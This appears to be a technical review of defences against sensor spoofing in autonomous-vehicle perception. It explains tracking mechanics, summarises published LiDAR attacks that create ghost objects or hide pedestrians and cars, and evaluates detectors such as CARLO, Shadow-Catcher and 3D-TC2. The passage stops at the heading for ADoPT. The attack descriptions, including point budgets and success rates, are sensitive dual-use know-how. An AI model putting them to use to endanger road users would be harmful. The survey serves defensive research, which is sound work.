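# Temporal and spatial consistency checks for injected and dropped objects in autonomous-vehicle tracking

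## How a vehicle tracks objects, and how the result can be falsified

Most autonomous vehicles keep a list of the cars, cyclists, pedestrians and other objects around them, and update it with every new frame of sensor data. Each entry gives an object's position, size, class and speed. The software relies largely on this list to decide when to brake, steer or speed up, so a false entry can make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, and a missing entry can leave it driving towards a person or a parked car.

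Researchers have proposed consistency checks to defend against people who cause such errors on purpose. A consistency check compares the software's output with something else that should agree with it. A temporal check uses earlier frames. For example, a car 30 m ahead cannot be 10 m ahead a tenth of a second later. A spatial check uses the geometry or content of the scene at the same moment. For instance, a solid car blocks laser light, so a laser sensor should record almost nothing in the space directly behind it. Temporal checks in particular use quantities that ordinary tracking software already computes.

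### From sensor frame to driving decision

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025), a survey of perception software, divides the usual driving system into sensing, perception, planning and control. The sensors are mostly cameras, radar and LiDAR. A LiDAR fires laser pulses in many directions and uses each pulse's direction and travel time to calculate the 3D position of the point that reflected it. The points from one frame make up a point cloud. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) notes that LiDAR can detect objects more than 200 m away but records no colour or texture, while cameras capture both but measure depth poorly. Advanced systems therefore usually combine LiDAR and cameras.

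Perception begins with detection. A detector, usually a neural network, turns a frame into a set of boxes, each with a class, such as car or person, and a confidence score. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo discarded LiDAR points that lay off the road, sorted the rest into a 512-by-512 grid, and used a network to estimate the probability that each cell belonged to an obstacle. It then grouped likely cells into clusters and drew a box around each cluster.

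A detection covers only one frame, so an association step decides which existing object each new detection belongs to. The sequence of detections assigned to an object is its track. In Apollo, the track also supplied the object's speed, acceleration and turning rate. A prediction step then extends each track into the future, the planner chooses an action such as stopping, yielding or changing lane, and the controller turns that choice into steering and braking. An error in an early step carries over to the later ones, which Stratil and colleagues count among the main weaknesses of this design.

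Some vehicles lack such a chain. End-to-end systems use one network to turn raw sensor data directly into a planned path, without an explicit object list. Stratil and colleagues report growing use of these systems in research and industry, with the companies Wayve and NVIDIA as examples. Some other designs keep separate outputs but follow objects only through the network's internal state, without giving each one a lasting identity. A check that compares an object with its own history needs a track, so it fits the step-by-step design best and may not fit the others at all.

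### The tracking cycle

The tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) follows a typical cycle and combines two old methods. The Kalman filter, from 1960, estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The Hungarian method, from 1955, pairs up two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. On KITTI, a standard collection of driving recordings, this simple tracker did better than the more complicated systems in the paper's comparison.

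The tracker stores eleven numbers for each track: three each for position, size and velocity, and one each for heading and detector confidence. For each new frame, it predicts the track's state by moving the position forward by one frame's worth of velocity and leaving the other numbers unchanged. The detector supplies new boxes as measurements. The tracker then scores every pairing of a predicted box with a measured one by how much they overlap, chooses the best overall set of pairs, and discards any pair whose overlap falls below a minimum. For each remaining pair, it replaces the prediction with a weighted average of prediction and measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

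Overlap is only one way to judge whether a pairing is plausible. Many trackers use the residual, the difference between where they predicted the object and where the sensor measured it. Half a metre of error means little for a distant object with few laser points on it and a good deal more for a near one, so these trackers divide the residual by its expected standard deviation σ and square the result:

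d² = ((measured − predicted) / σ)²

When several coordinates are compared at once, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ², and d² becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance. The tracker in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) rejects pairings whose d² is above the 95% limit, which a genuine match would exceed only 5% of the time. The Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, part of a widely used open-source driving system, limits Mahalanobis distance and also applies class-specific limits to plain distance and the object's area.

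If a car is 30 m ahead and closing at 5 m/s, with a frame every 0.1 s, the gap shrinks by 0.5 m per frame, so the tracker predicts 29.5 m for the next frame. In this example, the residual has a standard deviation of 0.4 m and the limit on d² is 6.63, which the statistical table *Critical values for χ²-distribution* gives as the 1% limit for a single coordinate. A measurement of 29.7 m has a residual of 0.2 m, or half a standard deviation, so d² is 0.25 and the measurement passes. A measurement of 27.0 m has a residual of −2.5 m, which is 6.25 standard deviations below the prediction, so d² is about 39 and the measurement fails. Measurements pass if they are within about 1.03 m of the prediction, from roughly 28.5 m to 30.5 m.

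How far an accepted measurement moves the estimate depends on how much of the 0.4 m comes from the prediction and how much from the sensor. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.24 m and the sensor 0.32 m, which combine to 0.4 m because 0.24² + 0.32² = 0.4². The measurement then gets a weight of 0.24² / 0.4², or 0.36, and the new estimate is 29.5 + 0.36 × 0.2, or about 29.57 m. The filter also slightly lowers its estimate of the closing speed, because the measured distance is greater than predicted.

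In a tracker like that of Weng and colleagues, the rejected measurement at 27.0 m becomes a candidate for a new object. The tracker records a missed frame for the old track and moves it by prediction alone, to 29.0 m in the following frame. It raises no alarm, because its limit is meant for matching measurements to tracks in ordinary traffic, where detectors often make mistakes. Designers may set this limit very loosely. For cars, Weng and colleagues got their best results by accepting any pair of boxes that overlapped by at least 1%. When they required 25%, the number of missed cars in their tests rose from 788 to 1,322.

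Motion is an even less reliable guide in camera images, because camera movement can shift every object abruptly. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* therefore also compares appearance, and accepts a pairing only if it passes both the motion and appearance tests. A tracker's accept-or-reject step is a kind of temporal check, but its designers tuned it to keep tracks continuous. A security check built on the same residual needs limits chosen for a different purpose.

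### Confirming new tracks and deleting old ones

Detectors report some false objects and miss some real ones. Trackers therefore confirm a track only after several detections, to avoid adding false objects, and delete it only after several misses, to avoid losing real ones.

Weng and colleagues measured the tracking errors that result from each choice, using cars in eleven KITTI recordings. None of the errors below involved an attacker.

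| Matches needed to confirm a track | Missed frames allowed | False cars | Missed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 797 | 693 |
| 3 | 2 | 365 | 788 |
| 5 | 2 | 278 | 988 |
| 3 | 1 | 380 | 964 |
| 3 | 3 | 503 | 775 |

The tracker scored best overall when it confirmed a track after three matches and allowed two missed frames before deleting it. Confirming a track at the first detection produced more than twice as many false cars as waiting for three matches. Waiting for five matches removed another 87 false cars but missed 200 more real ones. Allowing three missed frames instead of two kept only 13 more real cars and added 138 false ones, because tracks of cars that had left stayed in the list longer.

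Other trackers use different thresholds. The baseline in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which accompanied a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, keeps a score for each track. A matched detection adds its confidence to the score, a miss subtracts 0.3, and the score stays between 0 and 3. A track with the maximum score therefore reaches zero after ten consecutive misses. By default, the Autoware Foundation's tracker gives a track a lifetime of 1.0 s, produces output ten times a second, and leaves tentative objects out of the list it passes on.

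Vehicles keep moving during these delays. KITTI frames are 0.1 s apart, so three matches take about 0.3 s. At 60 km/h, a vehicle covers 5 m in that time and almost 17 m in one second.

Because of a tracker's rules for starting and ending tracks, an attack usually has to last more than one frame. A false object that appears in only one frame will usually never reach the planner, and a real object that vanishes for one frame will usually stay in the list of tracked objects because the tracker predicts its position. Even a short detection error can do lasting harm, however, if it corrupts a track's predicted motion. In *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016), an object that reappears after its track has ended gets a new identity. A temporal check that relies on such a tracker has no earlier data to compare with the returning object, so it cannot tell a pedestrian who steps out from behind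 a van from a false object that has just appeared.

### Four ways to falsify the list

An attack on this chain can leave the object list wrong in four ways:

- A ghost object is an entry for something that does not exist, such as a car on an empty road.
- A dropped object is a real object with no entry.
- A wrong class is a false label on a real object, for example "person" on a car. The position may be correct, but the planner will expect the wrong behaviour.
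- A displaced track puts a real object in the wrong place or on the wrong path, so that a parked car seems to be pulling out, or a car ahead seems to be leaving the lane.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, includes published attacks of all four kinds. Lasers aimed at a LiDAR have produced ghosts and dropped objects. Printed or projected patterns in view of a camera have caused missed objects and wrong classes, and have sometimes shifted a box far enough to pull its track away from the real object. A check depends less on which sensor was attacked than on the trace the falsification leaves. A ghost appears as a track with no earlier history. A dropped object's track ends although nothing hid the object and it had not left the field of view. A wrong class may conflict with the way the object moves, and a displaced track may produce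 a run of unusual residuals.

None of these traces proves an attack, because ordinary driving produces them too. Labels flip between similar classes often enough that the Autoware Foundation runs its pedestrian and bicycle models in parallel on the same object, and likewise its passenger-car and large-vehicle models. The categories also overlap. In the worked example, the false measurement at 27.0 m is at first a displaced detection, but after the tracker rejects it, it is a possible ghost and the real car is becoming a dropped object.

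### Attackers outside and inside the vehicle

An outside attacker changes the scene or the signal that reaches a sensor, for example with stickers, odd-shaped objects, projected images or laser light. The sensor works as designed but reports false data. Cao and colleagues point out that such an attack is hard for the sensor system to recognise because it needs no physical contact with the sensor and does not interfere with the processing or transmission of its digital output.

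Physics limits what this attacker can do. Zhang and colleagues list viewing angle, distance, weather and the number of false points the attacker can place as limits on laser attacks against LiDAR. A pattern made to fool a camera has to work from every distance and angle at which a moving vehicle sees it. A spatial check can exploit these limits, since a false object that the attacker can only partly reproduce is likely to break a rule that real objects follow.

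An inside attacker uses access to the vehicle's computers or internal network to alter data after the sensor has measured it. Range, aim and weather don't limit this attack, and the attacker may be able to edit whole point clouds or several sensors' data together. Much of the research on sensor attacks, including the survey by Zhang and colleagues, excludes network intrusions. Results from tests against outside attackers therefore may not apply to inside ones.

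An attacker's knowledge is separate from their position. Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the detection network, reasoning that someone could get it by reverse-engineering the software. An adaptive attacker, from either position, also knows about the consistency check and shapes the false data to satisfy it. A check that does very well against attackers who ignore it can do much worse against adaptive ones.

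### What tests on real sensors have shown

By 2019, other groups had used lasers to make a LiDAR record points where there was nothing. Cao and colleagues tested whether Apollo's detector would report such points as an obstacle. The simple patterns from earlier work all failed. When the group chose the points with full knowledge of the network, ghost obstacles appeared about 5 m ahead of the vehicle in around 75% of attempts. The group measured this rate in computer tests, keeping the false points within limits they had measured on a real LiDAR. They then studied the effects on driving in Apollo's simulator, using data recorded on real drives. The simulated vehicle braked hard in one case and stayed stopped at a junction in another.

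Physical tests over the following years were limited to short ranges and low speeds. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, lists eight earlier demonstrations by various groups, with ranges from 1 m to 15 m and a top speed of 5 km/h. Driving software did not control the target vehicle in any of them. Researchers did begin to test a wider variety of sensors. In 2024, Takami Sato and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine and Keio University reported on nine commercial LiDARs. They found weaknesses in both first-generation and later models, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*.

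In 2025 work presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Sato and colleagues moved the tests to a private road. A car with a roof-mounted LiDAR drove at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian who stood 2 m to the side of the lane, and the attack began when the car was about 110 m from the attacker. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in 100% of measurements beyond 30 m and in 96% between 20 m and 30 m. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 m and 40 m, so the attack caused the misses in that range. The group gives the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 m, excluding reaction time.

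The results for a LiDAR that tests whether returning pulses are its own need to be compared with how often the detector misses the pedestrian without an attack. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian under attack in every measurement beyond 40 m, in 87% between 30 m and 40 m, and in 50% between 20 m and 30 m. Without the attack, it missed the pedestrian in 47% of measurements between 30 m and 40 m and in 51% between 20 m and 30 m. The attack therefore had a real effect between 30 m and 40 m, but no visible effect between 20 m and 30 m.

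Duration matters as much as distance because trackers delete tracks that go too long without a detection. In a separate outdoor test with a stationary LiDAR of the same type, Sato and colleagues hid a car 12 m away with a 98% success rate for 15 s. A tracker that deletes tracks one second after their last detection would have had no track of the car for most of that time.

Ghosts were harder to produce on the road. At 60 km/h, the group placed an average of 1,016 false points in the point cloud when the car was 20 m to 30 m from a ghost wall, but only 248 at 50 m to 60 m. The test did not measure a driving response, and it used an older LiDAR with a predictable scanning pattern. Sato and colleagues say that random pulse timing, common in newer sensors, blocks this method. Zhang and colleagues judge that ghosts closer than 5 m remain difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors.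 They consider a moving ghost at medium range more practical, because the prediction step can project its path into a collision. A check limited to objects that suddenly appear right in front of the vehicle would miss that case.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a test vehicle driven by Autoware software. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under attack, in a run at up to 5 km/h, it failed to detect the mock car and hit it. In another run, at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The researchers could not test automated driving at high speed because the site did not allow it, and the software used only LiDAR to detect objects. There is strong evidence that someone at the roadside can make a LiDAR-based detector miss a real object at road speed, but it is still unclear from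 these tests how a commercial robotaxi with several kinds of sensor would respond. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, covers both how to carry out such attacks and how to detect them.

### Measuring a check's errors

Two rates describe how well a check separates attacks from normal driving. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. If a check flags 90 of 100 attacks and 20 of 1,000 normal cases, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. Most checks compute a score and compare it with a limit. A stricter limit catches more attacks but also flags more normal cases, so judging a check requires both rates.

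Even a small false positive rate produces frequent false alarms in a vehicle. An attack alarm set at the worked example's limit of 6.63 would flag 1% of genuine measurements, even with a perfect model of the sensor's noise. At ten frames per second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds for one tracked car, and two per second for twenty tracked objects. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would reduce the number of false alarms but slow the response.

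Attacks are also rare. Suppose an attacker interferes with one frame in 10,000, and a check has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Over a million frames, it flags 99 of the 100 attacked frames and 9,999 normal ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Attacks often make up a far larger share of test sets than of real driving, so the same two rates produce a much larger share of real alarms in testing. The false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per frame or per drive, since a check that wrongly flags 1% of frames may raise a false alarm in most drives.

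## CARLO and Shadow-Catcher: occlusion and shadow checks in one LiDAR frame

A check on a single LiDAR frame can evaluate an object as soon as the detector reports it, before a tracker has confirmed it. It uses the frame's point cloud and the detector's boxes to test whether the points in and around each box fit a solid object. Researchers published the best-known examples between 2020 and 2023, and assumed that attackers could place far fewer false points than they did in the 2025 road tests.

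### What a solid object does to a point cloud

A solid car blocks laser pulses, so its near side hides its interior and the road for some distance behind it. In the point cloud, the car appears as a thin shell of points with an empty region, its shadow, behind it.

False points do not block laser pulses. A LiDAR usually keeps one point per pulse, so each false point replaces the real point that the same pulse would have recorded. All the other pulses still pass through the ghost and reach the road or buildings beyond it. If an attacker can place only a few points, the ghost has gaps in both its body and its shadow.

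Detectors in use around 2020 did not account for this difference. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports that a fully visible car 5 m to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points, yet 60 false points had been enough to fool Apollo. Sun, Cao and colleagues found the same weakness in three detectors of different designs, each of which accepted a sparse car close ahead even when no object in front of it explained the missing points. Attacks with more than 60 false points succeeded in over 80% of attempts.

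### CARLO's two tests

Sun and colleagues built CARLO (short for "occlusion-aware hierarchy anomaly detection") to run after any detector, without retraining it. CARLO combines a slow test with a fast one.

The slow test measures free space. CARLO divides the detector's box into cubes with 25 cm sides and traces each pulse from the sensor to the point where it stopped. Every cube that a pulse crosses on the way must be empty. The score is the empty share of the box:

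f = free cubes / all cubes in the box

A box 4 m long, 1.75 m wide and 1.5 m high holds 672 cubes. If pulses cross only 70 of them, as they might with a real car, f is about 0.10. If pulses cross 600, f is about 0.89 and the box is probably a ghost. The group calculated f for real cars in KITTI's training data and for 600 simulated ghosts. The two ranges did not overlap, even after the group allowed for badly placed boxes. But tracing the pulses took about 100 ms per car, which is as long as the time between two KITTI frames.

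The fast test only counts points. Lines from the sensor to the edges of the box enclose a widening wedge of space, and CARLO sorts the points in that wedge into those in front of the box, inside it and behind it:

g = behind / (in front + inside + behind)

Suppose a real car has 10 points in front, 1,950 inside and 40 behind, which makes g 0.02. A ghost with 10 points in front, 60 inside and 230 behind has a g of 0.77. The count takes about 5 ms per box. It separated real cars from ghosts when the boxes were correct, but with normal detector errors, points from the road surface entered the count and the two ranges of g overlapped.

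CARLO therefore runs the count first, with two thresholds. It accepts boxes with a very low g, rejects boxes with a very high g, and sends only the rest to the free-space test. This reduces the average processing time to about 8.5 ms per car.

Sun and colleagues assumed an outside attacker who could place at most 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10°, a limit they took from laser experiments on a real LiDAR. They digitally inserted the ghosts 5 m to 8 m ahead of the vehicle in KITTI's roughly 15,000 scenes. With the largest ghosts, attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time without CARLO and less than 9.5% with it. The average success rate with CARLO was 5.5%. CARLO missed most of these ghosts because the detector had drawn their boxes slightly out of place, which moved their scores into the range of real cars.

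CARLO's precision, the share of flagged objects that really were ghosts, was at least 99.5%. It would be lower in ordinary driving, because every test scene contained a ghost. If CARLO finds 950 ghosts in 1,000 scenes with one ghost each, 99.5% precision means it also flags about five real cars. At ten frames per second, 1,000 frames last 100 seconds, so CARLO would delete a real car from one frame about every 20 seconds of ordinary driving. Sun and colleagues checked the false flags by hand and found that all were cars at least 40 m away, too far to affect immediate driving decisions.

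Sun and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who tried to shrink the box. The attack failed, but the attacker could only move the false points as one group, so the test covers a narrow range of adaptive attacks. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may appear. CARLO was much less effective in a later retest, which the next section covers.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* also describes a detector that learns occlusion during training. This approach cut the average attack success rate to about 2.3%, but it requires retraining the detector and slightly reduces accuracy on real cars.

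### Shadow-Catcher: examining the space behind the object

Sun and colleagues designed CARLO for cars, but pedestrians are easier to fake. In KITTI, the average car has 478 points, the average pedestrian 206 and the average cyclist 174, so 200 false points can match a typical pedestrian. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) ran CARLO on pedestrians and found that neither of its tests worked well. The values of g for real and fake pedestrians overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. In the free-space test, most pedestrians scored zero whether they had all their points or only 60, the number in a plausible fake, because even a few points fill such a small box.

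Shadow-Catcher examines the shadow instead. Hau and colleagues marked shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes to find out how reliably real objects have one. They found a shadow for 597 of 607 objects (98.3%), but for only 41 of 45 pedestrians. For instance, when a person stands directly in front of a parked car, it is impossible to tell which part of the empty space is the person's shadow.

For each box, Shadow-Catcher first predicts where the shadow should be. It draws lines along the ground from the sensor to the corners of the box, and the two outermost lines form the sides of the shadow. The length follows from similar triangles:

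l = d × h / (H − h)

Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the sensor's height. If the sensor is 1.8 m above the road, a child 1.2 m tall whose far side is 6 m away casts a 12 m shadow. Shadow-Catcher examines only the lowest 20 cm of this shadow region, which leaves out overhanging branches and road signs.

Real shadows still contain some stray points, so the program gives each point a weight that depends on its position. Points close to the object and close to the shadow's centre line count most. If a point lies a fraction r of the way along the shadow and a fraction s of the way from the centre line to the side, its weight is:

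w = 0.5^((r + s) / α)

The constant α controls how quickly the weight falls. The anomaly score is the average weight, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (average w − m) / (1 − m), where m = 0.5^(2/α) is the smallest possible weight

With α at 0.5, a point halfway along the centre line has a weight of 0.5, and a point in a far corner has a weight of 0.0625. A shadow that contains just these two points scores 0.23, slightly above the group's chosen limit of 0.2. The score is an average based on where the points lie, regardless of how many there are, so a single badly placed point can make a real object look suspicious.

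An attacker could exploit this to make the vehicle discard a real pedestrian as a ghost. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second stage, which clusters neighbouring points in a suspicious shadow. It uses the number of clusters and the number of points in each to classify the object as a ghost or a real object with false points in its shadow. In the group's data, 86.2% of real shadows had no clusters, compared with 4.4% of ghosts' shadows. The group calculates that an attacker who starts with an empty shadow needs at least 200 false points to mislead this stage.

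Hau and colleagues tested the method on 600 KITTI scenes, split equally among ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists placed 5 m to 8 m ahead. The attacker had the same 200-point budget as in the CARLO tests. The first stage had a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 6.9%. With twenty real objects in view, that is more than one false flag per frame on average, although the second stage can correct some of them. Missed ghosts were typically in places where the LiDAR had recorded no ground points anyway. False flags occurred when points from a larger object behind a real one fell inside the nearer object's predicted shadow.

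These rates also depend on accurate boxes. The group took the boxes of real objects from KITTI's hand-made labels and knew exactly where it had put the ghosts, so the test left out the badly placed boxes that caused most of CARLO's misses.

### How the attacker's point budget limits the range

Hau and colleagues expected Shadow-Catcher to work only up to about 10 m. Laser points spread out with distance, so a distant ghost needs fewer of them to look solid and to leave a convincing gap behind it. The group measured this with KITTI's 64-laser sensor:

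| Distance | Ground points in a 2 m square | Points on a car | Points on a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 1,295 | 4,858 | 1,187 |
| 5–10 m | 859 | 2,040 | 455 |
| 10–15 m | 288 | 865 | 207 |
| 15–20 m | 196 | 405 | 99 |
| 20–25 m | 103 | 208 | 62 |

At distances of 5 m to 10 m, 200 false points can replace less than a quarter of the ground points in a 2 m square. At 15 m to 20 m, they can replace every ground point in the square, which makes the false shadow look real.

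This range is longer with a denser LiDAR and shorter against a stronger attacker. The 200-point budget now looks low, since the ghost wall in the road tests by Sato and colleagues had about five times as many points at 20 m to 30 m. The sensor and the ghost differed from those in the KITTI tests, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but such an attacker is well outside the conditions in which CARLO and Shadow-Catcher were tested. Hau and colleagues write that no defence would work against an attacker who could match the LiDAR's point density. Sun and colleagues say that this would take around 1,500 points for a nearby car, and that an emergency stop would then be the safer response.

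### Finding dropped objects from their shadows

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher both start from a box that the detector reports, so they can't find objects that it misses. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) starts from the shadow instead. A missed object still blocks laser pulses, so a shadow with no reported object in front of it may reveal a dropped object.

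The search covers an area 10 m wide and 30 m long ahead of the vehicle. The program divides a thin layer at ground level into 30 cm cubes and groups neighbouring empty cubes into shadows. It then traces back from each shadow towards the sensor and collects the points in between, since whatever cast the shadow must be there. It removes the points inside boxes that the detector has already reported and treats any clusters among the rest as unreported obstacles. Tracing back from individual cubes helps in crowded scenes, where the shadows of several objects merge.

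In 7,480 KITTI scenes, the method matched shadows to 10,259 of the 10,426 labelled objects in the search area, or 98.4%. Most of the missed objects stood near the edge of the area, so their shadows fell outside it. The false positive rate was 11.9%, but these were largely real objects that KITTI does not label, such as road dividers and traffic lights. A vehicle should avoid those too, but they would wrongly set off an attack alarm.

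The method was better at detecting obstacles than at locating them precisely. The near edges of the estimated and true boxes were 1.8 m apart on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 m. The boxes overlapped by only 33.2% on average because the method draws its box around only the visible points. It also cannot classify the objects it finds. Processing took 36.5 seconds per scene, so Hau and colleagues suggest using the method for analysis after a drive until they can make it faster.

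None of these scenes contained an actual attack. The group simulated one by deleting objects from the list of labels, assuming that the attacker leaves the shadow alone. It did not test an attacker who also disturbs the shadow, and left that case for future work. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues showed that artificial shadows can also mislead detectors, and proposed a defence.

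### Testing an object part by part

Shadow checks depend on what lies behind an object, which in traffic is often another object. In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) looked at the object's own points instead. A detector gives the whole box one confidence score, which attackers try to raise. They found that the individual parts of a ghost often look less like a car than the whole ghost does.

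Point density also helps distinguish ghosts from real cars. In a sample of 1,000 real cars, the number of points per cubic metre fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, but in 1,000 ghosts, density had no clear relation to distance, and many were both close and sparse. A real car partly hidden behind another can also be close and sparse, so a simple density limit would not work, and Xiao and colleagues trained a small neural network to learn the pattern.

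The method, a local objectness test, divides the scene into columns that each cover one square metre of ground. The network receives the points in a column, along with their distances from the sensor, and classifies whether the column contains part of a real object. The program then calculates the share of columns under a detector's box that were classified as real. A car 4 m long and 2 m wide covers about eight columns. If only three of them are classified as real, the share is 0.375, and with a limit of 0.5 the program deletes the car from the detector's output.

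Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on three detectors with KITTI data, again with at most 200 false points. In most cases, the test removed at least 70% of the ghost cars. The best earlier defence removed less than 30% and reduced normal accuracy by a similar amount.

CARLO did well only against the type of attack Sun and colleagues designed it for. Shadow-Catcher removed fewer ghosts than the objectness test, and a strict limit made it delete many real cars. With its recommended limit of 0.2, one detector's average precision (a combined measure of how many real cars it finds and how many of its detections are correct) fell from 72.3% to 50.6% in scenes without an attack. This comparison may be somewhat unfair because Xiao and colleagues describe only Shadow-Catcher's anomaly score, not the second stage that can correct its false flags.

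The group also gave an adaptive attacker full access to the objectness network. Against the most vulnerable detector, the attacker's success rate fell from about 45% without the test to between 12.5% and 22% with it, depending on the version.

In a driving simulator, the test removed every ghost from Apollo's output and added about 9 ms per frame. Apollo braked hard for a ghost in 2 of 15 runs without the test and in none with it, a difference too small to prove much about driving. The method also cut attackers' success rate at making one detector report pedestrians as vehicles from 13.4% to between 3.4% and 5.5%.

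The network's confidence is lowest for distant vehicles, and it may delete real ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because a tracker drops an established object only after many consecutive misses. They put the chance of that at less than 0.1%. This estimate is safe only if misses in successive frames are largely unrelated, but a distant car looks much the same from one frame to the next, so its misses may be related.

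### Recovering a hidden car from its own points

Ordinary objects placed near a parked car can also make a detector miss it, without any spoofing laser. The car still reflects pulses, but its points mix with those of the added objects, and the detector no longer recognises the combined shape as a car. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, built a defence that separates the car's points from those of the added objects.

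The program removes the road surface from the point cloud, groups the remaining points ahead of the vehicle into clusters and picks the one most like a car. If the detector reported no vehicle there, the program treats the cluster as suspicious. A neural network then estimates the surface of the car that may be inside it. The program deletes points too far from that surface and returns the cleaned point cloud to the detector. Because the network only has to model the shape of cars, the designers did not need to predict what an attacker might place nearby.

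Zhang and colleagues tested four published attacks on KITTI data, in four distance bands from 10 m to 50 m. Without the defence, the detector found 11% to 26% of the target cars. In frames where the attack had succeeded, the defence recovered the car 88% to 95% of the time. Each of these recovery rates comes from only 60 frames, so the best and worst differ by four frames. The whole process took less than 0.06 seconds per frame. The group also ran the 2022 shadow search on two of the attacks. It found 83.3% of the hidden cars but took 17 to 18 seconds per frame.

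The network's training data included examples of all four attacks. When the group left two attacks out of training and tested on those two, the recovery rate was still 87% to 92%. When the group trained the network on random clusters of points instead of real attack examples, the rate ranged from 72% to 90% and was lowest beyond 40 m, where cars have few points.

The defence also worked outside KITTI. On real roads, it recovered a parked saloon car in 87% to 93% of attacked frames. It recovered an SUV in 93% of frames but a van in only 80%, even though the group had added both to the training data. In simulation, the system rarely raised false alarms, mistaking a bus shelter for a vehicle in 2.1% of frames and a billboard in 1.3%. That test covered four types of roadside object in six street scenes, a small sample of what a vehicle passes on a normal drive.

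All the attacks in these tests aimed to fool the detector, and none also tried to mislead the network that estimates the car's surface. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) see this gap as common, writing in *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* that existing defences often address specific attacks and give too little attention to attackers who adapt. In *Depth Priors-informed Purification Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also clean the point cloud, using prior knowledge about depth. They report that their method needs little computation and gives results comparable to the best neural-network defences.

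## 3D-TC2 and ADoPT: comparing each LiDAR frame with earlier ones

A check on a single frame gets weaker as attackers add more false points, because a dense enough fake object hides the road behind it just as a real car does. However dense it is, though, the fake object won't have appeared in earlier frames. A real car 15 m ahead was close to that spot a tenth of a second earlier, and the LiDAR probably recorded it there. 3D-TC2 (2021) and ADoPT (2023) look for objects that lack this history. 3D-TC2 compares the detector's boxes with a forecast made from earlier frames. ADoPT compares the points themselves across frames and needs no detector.

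### 3D-TC2: laying boxes over a forecast

Chengzeng You, Zhongyuan Hau and Soteris Demetriou built 3D-TC2, short for "3D temporal consistency check". Hau and Demetriou had also worked on Shadow-Catcher. The prototype uses MotionNet, an existing neural network that takes a series of past LiDAR frames and predicts an overhead grid map of the scene. Each cell has a label such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or background.

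Meanwhile, an ordinary detector draws boxes in the newest frame. 3D-TC2 lays each box over the predicted grid and counts the labels of the cells inside it. It flags the object if the most common label differs from the detector's class.

If the cells are 25 cm wide, a car's 4 m by 2 m box covers 128 of them. For a real car that has been in view for a second, the network might label 100 of them "vehicle", and the box passes easily. For a ghost on an empty road, the earlier frames contain only road, so nearly all 128 cells are background and the box fails. Small objects leave less room for error. A pedestrian's 75 cm square box covers nine cells, so a forecast that is off by one cell changes three of the nine votes.

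The designers tested 3D-TC2 on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings made with a 32-laser LiDAR. They put one ghost in each of 362 key frames, which are the frames labelled by hand. According to the project's public code page (YouChange, *3D-TC2*), only the current frame contained false points, and the 20 frames before it were clean. The nuScenes LiDAR records 20 frames a second, so the check had one second of clean data to use.

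With PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector, 3D-TC2 caught 98.6% of ghost cars, 95.0% of ghost cyclists and 56.9% of ghost pedestrians. It ran at about 41 frames a second, twice the sensor's frame rate.

The low pedestrian figure is probably due more to the detector than to the forecast. After a second of clean history, the grid should show background wherever a ghost appears, so almost any ghost with a box around it should fail the vote. But 3D-TC2 can only examine boxes that the detector reports. In a later retest with SECOND, another common detector, the share of ghost cyclists caught fell from 95.0% to 45.8%, while the share of ghost cars hardly changed, which supports this explanation. Some of these misses may be harmless, since a ghost that the detector does not report never enters the vehicle's object list.

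The 95.0% score for cyclists is very weak evidence that 3D-TC2 can tell a ghost cyclist from a real one. For genuine cyclists near the vehicle, the network labelled only 1.2% of the grid cells correctly. It had hardly learned to recognise cyclists, so a majority vote would reject almost every cyclist, real or ghost. A rule that flagged every cyclist would score 100% on this test. A vehicle that acted on 3D-TC2's flags would ignore real people on bicycles. The result for cars is more meaningful because the network recognises cars far better.

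### ADoPT: carrying old points forward

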